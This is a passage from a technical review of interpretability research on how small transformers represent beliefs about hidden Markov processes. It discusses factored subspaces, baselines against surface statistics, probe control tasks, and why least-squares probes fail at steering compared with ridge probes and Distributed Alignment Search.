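The two switches show why this separates the hypotheses. In a factored representation, a change in p always moves the activation in the same direction. In a joint one, raising p by a small amount δ changes the belief by

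δ (q, 1 − q, −q, −(1 − q))

and that direction depends on q. Pooling over many values of q would therefore reveal extra dimensions. With five processes, a factored representation should give two dimensions for each process, while a joint one could give as many as 2 × 3⁴ = 162.

At initialisation, the effective dimensions of the five processes added up to far more than the effective dimension of their pooled data, so the processes were sharing directions. After training, the sum was 14 and the pooled figure was 12. Each Bloch Walk process needed four components to explain 95 per cent of its variance, twice the predicted number, though the first two carried far more variance than the rest.

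Agreement between the sum and the pooled figure rules out shared directions between the subspaces. It doesn't show that the subspaces are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, though Shai and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are. For example, two lines ten degrees apart each have one dimension and together span two, so the numbers agree even though the lines are almost parallel.

Their second measure does test the angles. For two subspaces, take orthonormal bases Q₁ and Q₂ and compute

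overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / d

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the double bars mean that all the matrix's entries are squared and added. The result is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces, 0 at right angles and 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller. The two nearly parallel lines would score 0.97. Over training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two components of each, which is where a two-dimensional belief should be.

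Low overlap is easy to get in a wide residual stream. Two random planes in 120 dimensions overlap by one sixtieth on average. But the trained activations mostly occupy about 12 dimensions, where random planes would overlap by one sixth, a more demanding baseline. Shai and colleagues projected the activations onto just the first two components for each process and still recovered most of its belief geometry, which is the best evidence that these planes are the right ones.

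### The split begins at the embedding

The trained network separated the processes in its token embeddings, before any layer had acted. The embedding matrix had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, so the 433 vectors varied in about 12 directions. Giving every subtoken its own position takes 12 dimensions, two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol alphabet. Successive principal components sorted the tokens by the subtokens of different processes. The random embeddings at the start of training had no such pattern.

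The network has thus learned that, for example, tokens 12 and 347 share a subtoken, purely from what tends to follow each of them. This is useful for prediction because two tokens with the same first subtoken have the same effect on the belief about the first process. A network that represents this effect once can use it for all 144 tokens that share a given Mess3 subtoken.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) found a similar split in a different task. The sequences describe a cause, which may be hidden or visible, and its two effects. Each of these three variables is either plus or minus, and each context has its own six tokens, one for each combination of variable and value. In networks with only 4,051 parameters, a token's embedding was mostly the sum of one vector for its variable and another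 for its value, with a small interaction term. That term came almost entirely from the difference between the cause and its effects, so it also followed the structure of the process.

### Fewer dimensions first, then more

When the factors are conditionally independent, a factored representation loses no predictive accuracy, so finding one in a network doesn't show that networks are biased toward factoring. Shai and colleagues therefore made factoring less accurate by passing each token through a noisy channel, which replaced it with a random other token with probability ε.

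Such noise correlates the beliefs, because a single error corrupts the evidence about every process. Suppose a token should report the settings of two fair switches, but half the time the channel replaces it with one of the other three tokens, chosen uniformly. After the token for 00, the exact belief over 00, 01, 10 and 11 is (0.500, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167). Each switch is at 0 with probability two thirds, and multiplying the separate beliefs gives (0.444, 0.222, 0.222, 0.111). The product puts too little probability on both switches being at 1, because multiplying assumes that errors in the two readings are independent.

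Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels, from no noise to ε = 0.5. At every level, the effective dimension of the activations fell to about ten within hundreds of steps. For ε up to 0.05, it then stayed close to the noiseless case for the rest of training. For ε of 0.1 or more, the activations gradually spread into more dimensions as the loss kept falling. Even at the highest noise levels, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

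They conclude that the factored solution is an attractor, which networks find quickly and leave only under sustained pressure from the loss. They argue that a network without a bias towards factoring would use whatever representation minimised the loss, so the early factored phase shows "a genuine inductive bias of the architecture".

### Does the order of learning show a preference?

The observation is solid, but the conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. A network a few hundred steps into training has not yet minimised anything. If it learns the most useful things first, it will pass through a factored stage whenever the separate beliefs are more useful than the correlations, as they usually are. In the example with two noisy switches, the token provides 0.144 nats of information about the pair, and the separate beliefs retain 0.113 nats (79 per cent), even though half the tokens are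 wrong.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found the same order of learning in text with no factors deliberately built in. They trained a transformer to fill in masked words and tested it on artificial copies of its training text, each of which preserved interactions among only a limited number of tokens. The loss on copies with low-order interactions stopped improving after about 60 passes through the data, while the loss on copies with higher-order interactions kept falling. The parallel is loose because these interactions are between tokens rather than hidden variables, but a correlation between two beliefs is also higher-order than either belief alone.

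*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) is a closer match. It gives an exact solution for the training dynamics of a small linear network. The data has two binary concepts, shape and colour, plus an interaction that depends on their combination. The paper tracks the cosine between the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects and the same direction among blue ones. A cosine of 1 means that the network represents shape along the same direction for both colours, as expected in a factored representation.

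In their solution, shape and the interaction each grow at a rate set by the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. If this product is 25 times larger for shape than for the interaction, and both start at 0.01 in the theory's normalised units, the cosine rises from 0 to about 0.99 before falling back to 0.67. The network therefore looks almost perfectly factored partway through training but less so later, as in the noise experiment. This happens because shape is the stronger signal and the interaction partly catches up, not because anything in the model favours factoring itself.

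The optimiser may matter as well. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. In theory and in small experiments, gradient descent learned strong components one after another, while Muon learned them all at once. In one task, several input and output formats shared a simple rule. The network trained with gradient descent learned the rule and used about four dimensions in the shared layer. The network trained with a simplified version of Muon fitted the training data equally well but used many more dimensions and failed on new pairings of formats. Whether a network finds shared low-dimensional structure can therefore depend on the optimiser alone. Shai and colleagues trained with Adam, so their experiment doesn't show that the bias comes from the architecture.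 Repeating it with Muon would help test this and take little compute.

Other architectures seem to share some of the transformer's bias. Shai and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the five independent processes, and in all of them linear maps recovered the five beliefs from the activations. In a plain recurrent network of width 32, ten components explained 95 per cent of the variance, as in the transformer. At width 64 it took about 16, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, was similarly spread out even at width 32. A recurrent network of width 256 had room for the joint form but still came closer to the factored one. The bias looks common to networks trained by gradient descent on such data, though somewhat stronger in transformers.

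The data may also contribute more than any property of the networks. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, cautions that an apparent bias towards simple patterns might really be a bias towards frequent ones, if simple patterns are also common in the data. A planted process could distinguish these explanations by making correlations between the parts more useful for prediction than separate beliefs about each part. For example, tokens could indicate reliably whether two switches match but only unreliably how each is set. A network with a real bias towards factoring should still track the individual settings first, while one that learns the strongest signal first should start with whether the switches match.

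### What the dimension count can miss

All of this relies on the effective dimension, but a count that stops at 95 per cent of the variance ignores whatever is in the last 5 per cent, which could be a lot. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. This was partly because features learned earlier tended to take up more variance.

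Correlations between hidden variables are the kind of feature that a network would learn late and represent with little variance. The figure of 135 dimensions for the joint form depends on the network storing every part of the joint belief at its natural scale. A network that stored the products of beliefs at a tenth of that scale could still read them, because a later layer can multiply a weak signal by a large weight, but they would account for almost none of the variance. A low-variance direction may also have no effect on the output. On a single Mess3 process, Emneby and colleagues found that a least-squares probe could read the belief from directions that had almost no variance and did not affect the output.

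Shai and colleagues fitted probes only to the separate beliefs. One can also probe for the correlations between any two processes by computing the exact joint belief, subtracting the product of the two separate beliefs, and fitting a probe to the remainder. In the noise experiment, refitting this probe at each checkpoint would show directly when the network recovers the correlations.

Without such a probe, there is another explanation for the low dimension of the last layer. For independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five subtokens, so

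log P(token) = log P(subtoken 1) + … + log P(subtoken 5)

The last layer has to supply these logarithms to the softmax, and they are already a sum of five separate parts. Each Mess3 process contributes two dimensions of scores and each Bloch Walk process contributes three, for a total of 12. The five contributions are also orthogonal as vectors of 432 scores, because every subtoken of one process appears equally often with every subtoken of another. A last layer that supplied the right scores and little else would therefore look factored, however the earlier layers computed them. The embedding is evidence that the split starts earlier, but the dimension counts come from the last layer.

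The same reasoning complicates the expansion under noise. The probability of a token is then

(1 − ε) P + ε (1 − P) / 431

where P is its probability before the noise. The logarithm of this is no longer a sum of five parts. A network that kept five entirely separate beliefs would still need extra dimensions in its last layer to produce the right scores. Some of the growth may therefore come from formatting the output rather than from recovering correlations.

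This ambiguity arises because, as Shai and colleagues say, each process's predictive vector corresponds one-to-one with its next-subtoken distribution. Mess3 has this limitation even on its own, and so does the Bloch Walk, whose two coordinates follow directly from differences between its subtoken probabilities. Making RRXOR one of the five processes would break this correspondence. If the network still gave the RRXOR belief its own subspace in the earlier layers, the output scores could not explain it.

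The evidence is also almost entirely geometric. Shai and colleagues did not test whether moving the activation within one process's plane changes the predicted probabilities of that process's subtokens and leaves those of the other four processes unchanged, as it should if the planes work as separate parts.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) reports a test of this kind on ten pretrained language models. The test documents switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The models' activations encoded two counts, the number of sentences since the last switch of language and the number since the last change of topic. Removing the plane for the language count cut a newly trained decoder's above-chance accuracy on that count by 84 per cent, while removing the topic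 plane cut it by only 1.6 per cent. The two counts also combined almost additively. Interactions between them accounted for 10 per cent of the variance between the average activations for the nine combinations, compared with 5 per cent expected from sampling alone.

However, the planes were not orthogonal. The smaller angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes, and each plane contained some information about the other's count. Moving an activation within a plane produced the intended decoded count 94 per cent of the time. But when Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted the language count from one to two in this way, the models' preference between an English and a German continuation did not change consistently, even though that preference depended on the position in the schedule.

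## Ruling out surface statistics

Activations could fit beliefs well even if the transformer had learned nothing. In many HMMs, old tokens soon stop mattering, so the last few tokens almost determine the belief. A transformer with random weights already carries those tokens in its residual stream, mixed arbitrarily, and a regression can reconstruct the belief from the mixture. A high R² would then show only that the information was available, not that training had built anything. The probe would be picking up surface statistics, which are regularities that can be computed from recent tokens without tracking a latent state.

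### A belief built from two tokens

Mess3 shows how little the regression needs. Across its nine two-token contexts, the belief in state 1 is roughly

0.03 + 0.58 [last token is A] + 0.34 [token before it is A]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. After A and then B, the formula gives 0.37, and the exact belief is 0.355. With matching formulas for the other two states, it accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the belief over these contexts. Longer contexts need more terms, and no such sum reproduces the finest detail of the fractal, but a probe can get a very good score without that detail.

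A random transformer supplies the terms. Its embedding gives each token its own direction. With small random weights, each attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier positions, so it adds a blurred record of the earlier tokens to the residual stream. Mess3 has three tokens, which take two dimensions per position, so a full record of the ten-token window would need only 20 of the 64 dimensions. Some of that record will be faint, but a linear probe can amplify it.

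Recent tokens alone are often enough to approximate the full belief. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) proves that, for HMMs whose tokens reveal enough about the latent state, a belief computed from a window of recent tokens approaches the full belief as the window grows. When each token carries only weak evidence, it shifts the belief slightly and the shifts are nearly additive, so we can estimate how fast the approximation improves. Each later transition of the HMM shrinks an old shift to at most λ times its size, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The last h tokens therefore leave about λ²ʰ of the variance unexplained in the direction that fades most slowly.

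### What each control excludes

Shai and colleagues (2024) shuffled the beliefs among contexts, which rules out only the possibility that the regression could have fitted anything. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a stricter shuffle that moves the whole series of labels from one sequence to another, so the labels keep their dependence on position and their smoothness over time. On its parity task, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd, probes fitted to the shuffled labels stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, while those fitted to the real labels were almost perfect.

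Testing a probe on held-out data rules out memorisation of individual contexts, provided that the held-out contexts are separate from those used to fit it. When the process changes slowly, neighbouring positions in a sequence have nearly the same belief, so a random split of positions puts near-copies in both the fitting and test sets. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its language-model experiments by testing a probe on a sequence not used to fit it.

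An untrained network of the same design excludes explanations based on the architecture and the initial weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a significance test. It fits the same probe to B randomly initialised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

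One test compared the trained language model BERT with 100 copies that had random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random copies only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers. Under the formula, a handful of untrained networks is too few, because with five, p can never fall below one sixth.

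Another reference network keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers, which isolates what the layers add. In a small Pythia model, a probe for the coordinates of place names had an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* compares its network with one trained on similar text without the hidden process, which rules out the possibility that any training on text would have produced the same result.

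None of these comparisons directly tests whether recent tokens are sufficient. That requires predicting the belief from the last k tokens without the network. The simplest way is a linear regression on indicators for each token at each position. A table of the average belief for every string of k tokens is a stronger test, since no function of those tokens can have a lower squared error. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) uses a related control, fitting the activations to the beliefs of a model that remembers only three tokens. For the four-symbol Bloch Walk, this model has 64 states, matching the width of the networks.

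Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a general way to report such comparisons. The floor is the R² available from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the R² available from the full input. The useful figure is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling for an exact belief is 1, because the tokens determine the belief. Garg rechecked several published probes in this way, including one that reads the state of an Othello board from a transformer trained on lists of moves. Guessing each disc's colour from the player who placed it, ignoring later flips, gets 80 per cent of the squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty got 74 per cent, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or empty got 99 per cent, well above its floor of 81.

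Subtracting a floor can understate what a network encodes if the network has discarded the information available from recent tokens and kept only the rest. A probe of its activations could score below the floor. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore fit one probe to the baseline features and another to those features together with the activations, and report the difference in scores (*Conditional probing*, 2021). Information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. Using this method, they found that only the information already available from the word itself was fading.

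### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

Another worry is that the probe learns the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on labels that no language model could have learned. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

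| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained almost nothing on the real task but could memorise far more, which is a good argument for linear probes. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6 per cent, slightly lower than the first layer's, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy might come from word identities being easier to read there.

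Two later papers questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the task is unlike language because the best strategy for random labels is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a randomly initialised model and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity.

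For belief probes, the original control task would be uninformative. A process with six tokens has six embeddings, and a linear map from 64 dimensions can give them any labels. A more useful control ties the arbitrary labels to the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict a language model's success from its hidden states. A probe might only detect a state's position and predict the success rate there, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

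The equivalent for an HMM would be to shuffle the exact beliefs among contexts that end in the same k tokens. This keeps the beliefs' relationship to the last k tokens but removes their relationship to earlier ones, so the gap between the real and shuffled scores would measure what the activations encode about the earlier tokens.

### The case where training added nothing

The strongest evidence for the surface-statistics objection comes from *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, which compares belief probes with an untrained network and a token history. The paper's process has four latent states and six tokens, with a fixed transition matrix and emissions that vary across three levels of observability. At the easy level, three of the states each emit one particular token 72 to 78 per cent of the time. At the hard level, no state emits any token more than 25 per cent of the time.

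The experiment trained five two-layer networks at each level, all with a residual stream of width 64. A linear probe then estimated the exact belief from their activations on held-out sequences. In the table, KL is the average divergence between the exact belief and the probe's estimate, so lower is better.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², trained network | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
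| KL, trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| KL, untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| KL, last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |

The untrained networks did about as well as the trained ones at every level, and four tokens of history with no network did as well or better. At the hard level, the error from using the history was about a seventh of the trained network's. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the networks had learned to track beliefs.

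The eigenvalue estimate explains why so little history is enough. For this transition matrix, λ is about 0.65, so when the evidence is weak, the last four tokens should leave about 0.65⁸, or 3 per cent, of the variance unexplained. The hard-level results are consistent with this estimate. If the KL is proportional to the unexplained variance, as it roughly is for small errors, the trained network's 22 per cent corresponds to about 3 per cent for the token history.

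### Recovering the transitions

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* also tests whether the activations fall into four groups that follow one another in the same pattern as the latent states.

1. Collect activations from the output of a chosen layer and sort them into four clusters with the K-means algorithm.
2. Match each cluster to a latent state, using the true states on calibration data.
3. Freeze the clusters, label every position in new sequences, and count how often each label follows each other label.
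4. Measure the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and these counts, averaged over the four states.

| Source of the labels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| last four tokens | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

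At the easy level, an untrained network gave almost the same result as the trained one, although the trained network did much better than the shuffled and random label baselines. Training clearly helped only at medium observability, where it lowered the divergence in all five seeds, by 0.049 on average. At the hard level, the recovered transitions were no better than random.

The four-token history did poorly here, but that should not count for much, because k-means gives all four positions equal weight and can form clusters around an old token as easily as around the latest one. When a regression set the weights, the same four tokens matched or beat the networks. A fairer baseline would cluster the beliefs predicted from those tokens.

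The recovered labels behave only approximately like a Markov chain. Knowing the current label lowers the loss in predicting the next one by 0.104 nats at the easy level, 0.032 at medium and almost nothing at hard. Also knowing the previous label lowers the loss by a further 0.011 nats at easy and 0.005 at medium. With a second transition matrix, recovery again worsened as observability fell, but that test compared recovery only with shuffled and random labels, so it does not replicate the advantage of training. A sparse autoencoder did not improve recovery at any level.

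Two interventions test whether the clusters affect the model's output. A swap replaces the activation at one position with an activation from another context, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. State forcing replaces the activation with the centre of a cluster and compares the output with the token probabilities of the matching latent state.

| KL divergence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
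|---|---|---|---|
| change in output, donor from same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| change in output, donor from different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| distance from target state, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| distance from target state, right centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| distance from target state, wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

At the easy and medium levels, it matters a lot which cluster is used. At the hard level, forcing the wrong state works about as well as forcing the right one. Even the right cluster's centre never brings the output all the way to the target. This is expected, because the target assumes the state is known with certainty, and it can never be inferred with certainty from the tokens.

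These interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. The label of the chosen site suggests it is the output of the second and last layer. If so, the output at a position depends only on the vector being replaced, so a swap produces the donor's prediction. The test then shows that contexts in the same cluster have similar predictions, which is likely in any network whose final vectors are close together. Untrained networks would have been a useful control here too.

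### Where training does add structure

In other experiments, training clearly improved on the untrained network. Farrugia-Roberts's Mess3 curves begin at the start of training, so the long fall in probe loss shows the improvement over the untrained network. In the network that Shai and colleagues trained on five parallel processes, the overlap between the processes' subspaces fell below the range found in a set of random networks.

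Li and colleagues made both comparisons on the belief itself. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token sequences from processes with two hidden variables, the second of which has three states but only two symbols. One direction of the belief about that variable affects predictions of later tokens but not of the next one. Probes decoded the belief more accurately from every trained network than from an untrained network or from the last eight tokens, and the same was true of the component along that direction. In these networks, then, the probes found more than surface statistics.

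### Why the results might differ

Three differences seem large enough to matter. The discussion below is analysis, because no experiment has varied the relevant conditions one at a time.

One is memory. In one of the worlds that Li and colleagues used, the second variable changes only once in 50 steps on average. Its λ is 0.97, so if the evidence were weak, the last eight tokens would leave about 61 per cent of the variance unexplained. Its tokens are fairly informative, so the actual figure is lower, but a network still has far more to add than in a process whose λ is 0.65.

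The amount of training differs even more. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* used 1,200 training sequences in batches of 256 for between 6 and 30 passes, or roughly 30 to 150 weight updates, and stopped training once the validation loss was within 0.02 nats of the ideal. Li and colleagues trained on fresh sequences for 40,000 steps and ended within 0.0005 nats of the ideal. Farrugia-Roberts trained for at least 10 million steps.

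How strict the 0.02 tolerance is depends on how much the context can lower the loss, which one can calculate from the published matrices. Knowing the previous token lowers the ideal loss by about 0.109 nats at the easy level, 0.041 at medium, and only 0.0001 at hard. Even perfect knowledge of the latent state would lower it by just 0.019 nats at the hard level, so a predictor that ignored the context and always gave the overall token frequencies would have met the tolerance there. The trained networks finished 0.019 nats above the ideal, so they probably predicted worse than that simple predictor. The hard level therefore compares an untrained network with one that had learned almost nothing about the context, and it cannot show what a well-trained network would represent.

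The objection is strongest at the easy level. The networks there had achieved at least four fifths of the improvement in prediction that context makes possible, yet the belief probe scored about the same as before training. The probe could not detect this learning because the belief was already so easy to reconstruct from recent tokens.

The last difference is how hard the target is to read from random activations. Six tokens fit easily into 64 dimensions, but the five-process experiment has 432 ordinary tokens and a residual stream of width 120, so random embeddings cannot keep all the tokens linearly separable. A linear map from such embeddings would explain only about 28 per cent of the variance in an arbitrary property of the latest token. An untrained network is therefore a much weaker baseline in that experiment, and a good fit after training is better evidence.

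### Reporting the margin at every checkpoint

These comparisons suggest reporting two margins at every checkpoint: the probe's score minus its score on the same network at step zero, and the probe's score minus that of a table of the last k tokens. Neither margin is enough alone. The probe might beat its step-zero score only because the trained network stores the latest tokens more cleanly, and a probe on an untrained network might beat a four-token table because attention mixes in older tokens.

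The process has to allow both margins to be above zero. Slow transitions and weakly informative tokens help, and k should be large enough to cover any plausible shortcut. Parity is an extreme case, since the last few of a series of fair coin flips give no information about the parity of the whole series. By the end of training, the excess loss also has to be well below the reduction in loss that tokens older than the last k can provide. Otherwise, a margin of zero might mean only that training stopped too early.

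The probe should preferably not penalise large weights. Li and colleagues took a belief stored exactly in a set of activations and shrank one component to 3 per cent of its size. An ordinary least-squares probe still recovered that component with an R² of 0.954, but a penalised probe's R² was only 0.139. With a penalised probe, a change in scale during training could therefore look like a gain or loss of information. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* used a penalised probe for both its trained and untrained networks, so its comparison may partly reflect the scale at which each network represented the belief.

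## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe that does better on the trained network than on an untrained one, and better than a table of recent tokens, shows that training put information about the belief into the residual stream. The rest of the network might still not use that information. After the final normalisation in the Mess3 network, for example, the unembedding turns 64 numbers into three scores. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prediction depends on only two directions in the 64-dimensional space. A probe can use all 64 dimensions, including any information that remains from earlier layers' computations.

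To find out whether the network uses a belief, researchers have to change the belief and see what happens to the output. An unpenalised probe is good at detecting faint information, but Emneby and colleagues found that its directions can be almost useless for changing the network's predictions.

### Steering, interchange and alignment search

Steering starts from a probe, b̂ = Wa + c, and a desired change in the belief, δb. The usual edit is the smallest change in the activation that moves the probe's reading by δb:

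Δa = W⁺ δb

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. An interchange instead copies the activation's component along a chosen direction from another context, so the copied value is one that the network itself produced.

Both methods need a direction to edit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) to find one. The paper illustrates the problem with a network that has two hidden units and computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. One might try to change the first input to 1 by copying the first hidden value, 0.60, from a run on (1, 1). The sum then rises only to 1.54, so the output stays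 "false", although 1 AND 1 is true. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives the right answer, because each input then has its own coordinate.

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Multiply the activations from two contexts by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the space.
2. Copy a fixed number of coordinates from one context to the other.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
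4. Adjust R by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen, to bring the output closer to what the copied values should produce.

DAS trains its directions on the results of interventions, not on how well they decode the belief. Its success at interventions is therefore unsurprising, and Emneby and colleagues use it mainly as a reference for judging the probes.

### The original Mess3 network, retested

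Emneby and colleagues recorded the activations of the network trained by Shai and colleagues at the final layer normalisation, for every context of up to eight tokens. They fitted an ordinary least-squares probe and several ridge probes, which minimise the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They tried about a dozen values of λ and chose the one with the lowest intervention loss. They steered from three starting beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, to 496 target beliefs spread evenly across it.

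| | Least-squares probe | Ridge probe | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in decoding the belief | 0.0000946 | 0.00399 | 0.00321 |
| Intervention loss | 0.214 | 0.00195 | 0.00188 |
| Variance of activations along its directions | 0.0000000116 | 5.10 | 9.72 |
| Angle to the DAS plane | 89.8° | 28.9° | 0° |

The decoding error for DAS comes from a linear map fitted to its two coordinates. The least-squares probe decodes 42 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering along it barely changes the output. The ridge probe's intervention loss is about 110 times lower. Steering typically leaves the output a distance of 0.46 from its target with the least-squares probe and 0.04 with the ridge probe.

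The usual scores would not reveal this. Even the ridge probe's error corresponds to an R² of about 0.97 or higher, so a paper that reported only R² could describe either probe as an excellent fit. Testing on held-out contexts would not reveal it either. When Emneby and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data, the least-squares probe still decoded about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe and still failed to steer.

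Each angle is the larger of the two angles between a pair of planes. Two random planes in 64 dimensions would usually be close to 90 degrees apart by this measure, so the least-squares plane is about as far from the DAS plane as a random plane would be. The ridge probe's plane is much closer, although intervention data was used only to choose the penalty, not to fit the probe.

### How a useless direction gets most of the weight

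Emneby and colleagues explain the failure by looking at the principal components of the activations. These are uncorrelated with one another, so a regression onto the belief sets the weight of each one separately:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of samples. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. The table works through two invented directions, with λ/n set to 0.1 where there is a penalty.

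| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5 | 0.00000001 |
| Covariance with the belief | 0.5 | 0.0000001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.1 | 10 |
| Weight with a penalty | 0.098 | 0.000001 |
| Variance in the belief that it explains | 0.05 | 0.000001 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives the quiet direction 100 times the weight of the loud one, even though the quiet direction explains 50,000 times less of the belief's variance. Adding the penalty removes the quiet direction from the probe and barely affects the loud one.

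Steering makes the problem worse, because the smallest edit that changes the probe's reading moves the activation mostly along the directions with the largest weights. To raise the unpenalised probe's reading by 1, the edit moves the activation by 0.1 along the quiet direction, which is 1,000 standard deviations, and by only 0.001 along the loud one, which is less than a two-thousandth of a standard deviation. With the penalty, the edit is almost entirely along the loud direction and has a length of about 10.

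The same arithmetic applies to the real probes. Both read nearly the same beliefs, so the lengths of their edits should differ by a factor of roughly the square root of the ratio of their variances. By that estimate, the least-squares edit is about 1/21,000 as long as the ridge edit. It changes the probe's reading by the full amount while hardly moving the activation.

Too strong a penalty also raises the intervention loss. On Mess3 this happens even though the ridge plane does not turn back away from the DAS plane, probably because the penalty shrinks the weights, and inverting smaller weights gives a larger edit. If λ/n were 5 in the example, the loud direction's weight would be half as large and the edit twice as long, so steering would overshoot. Rescaling the edits would show how much of the rise this explains.

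### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues repeated the comparison on the language model Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 prompts, each giving a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. They fitted probes for the birth year to the 4,096-dimensional residual stream at layer 8, after the name. They then copied the component along a single direction from one person's prompt to another's, and compared the model's average predicted decade with the decade the first person was born in.

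| | Least-squares probe | Ridge probe | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² for the birth year | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Intervention loss, in squared decades | 13.7 | 7.07 | 6.42 |
| Angle to the DAS direction | 84.7° | 26.3° | 0° |

The three methods rank in the opposite order for decoding and for steering. Not intervening also gives a loss of 13.7. Even DAS leaves a typical error of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 for no intervention, so a single direction at this layer gives only partial control over the answer.

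In this experiment, held-out data did reveal that the least-squares probe was overfitting. On an 80/20 split, its error rose from 0.05 on the fitted prompts to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The least-squares probe had fitted sampling noise in the low-variance directions. In any finite sample, a direction unrelated to the birth year still has a small covariance with it, typically the product of the two standard deviations divided by √n. With 8,000 prompts and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 would get a weight of about 1.1, while a useful direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target would get only 0.25.

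Variance alone does not identify the useful direction. The largest principal component has a variance of 25,570, but the best ridge probe gives it little weight and reads a direction with a variance of 3.83. A strong ridge penalty favours directions with high covariance with the target, which are not necessarily those that vary most.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The Mess3 network may still use the belief even though the steering failed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example from brain recording. One channel records a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and another records only d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s perfectly. The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

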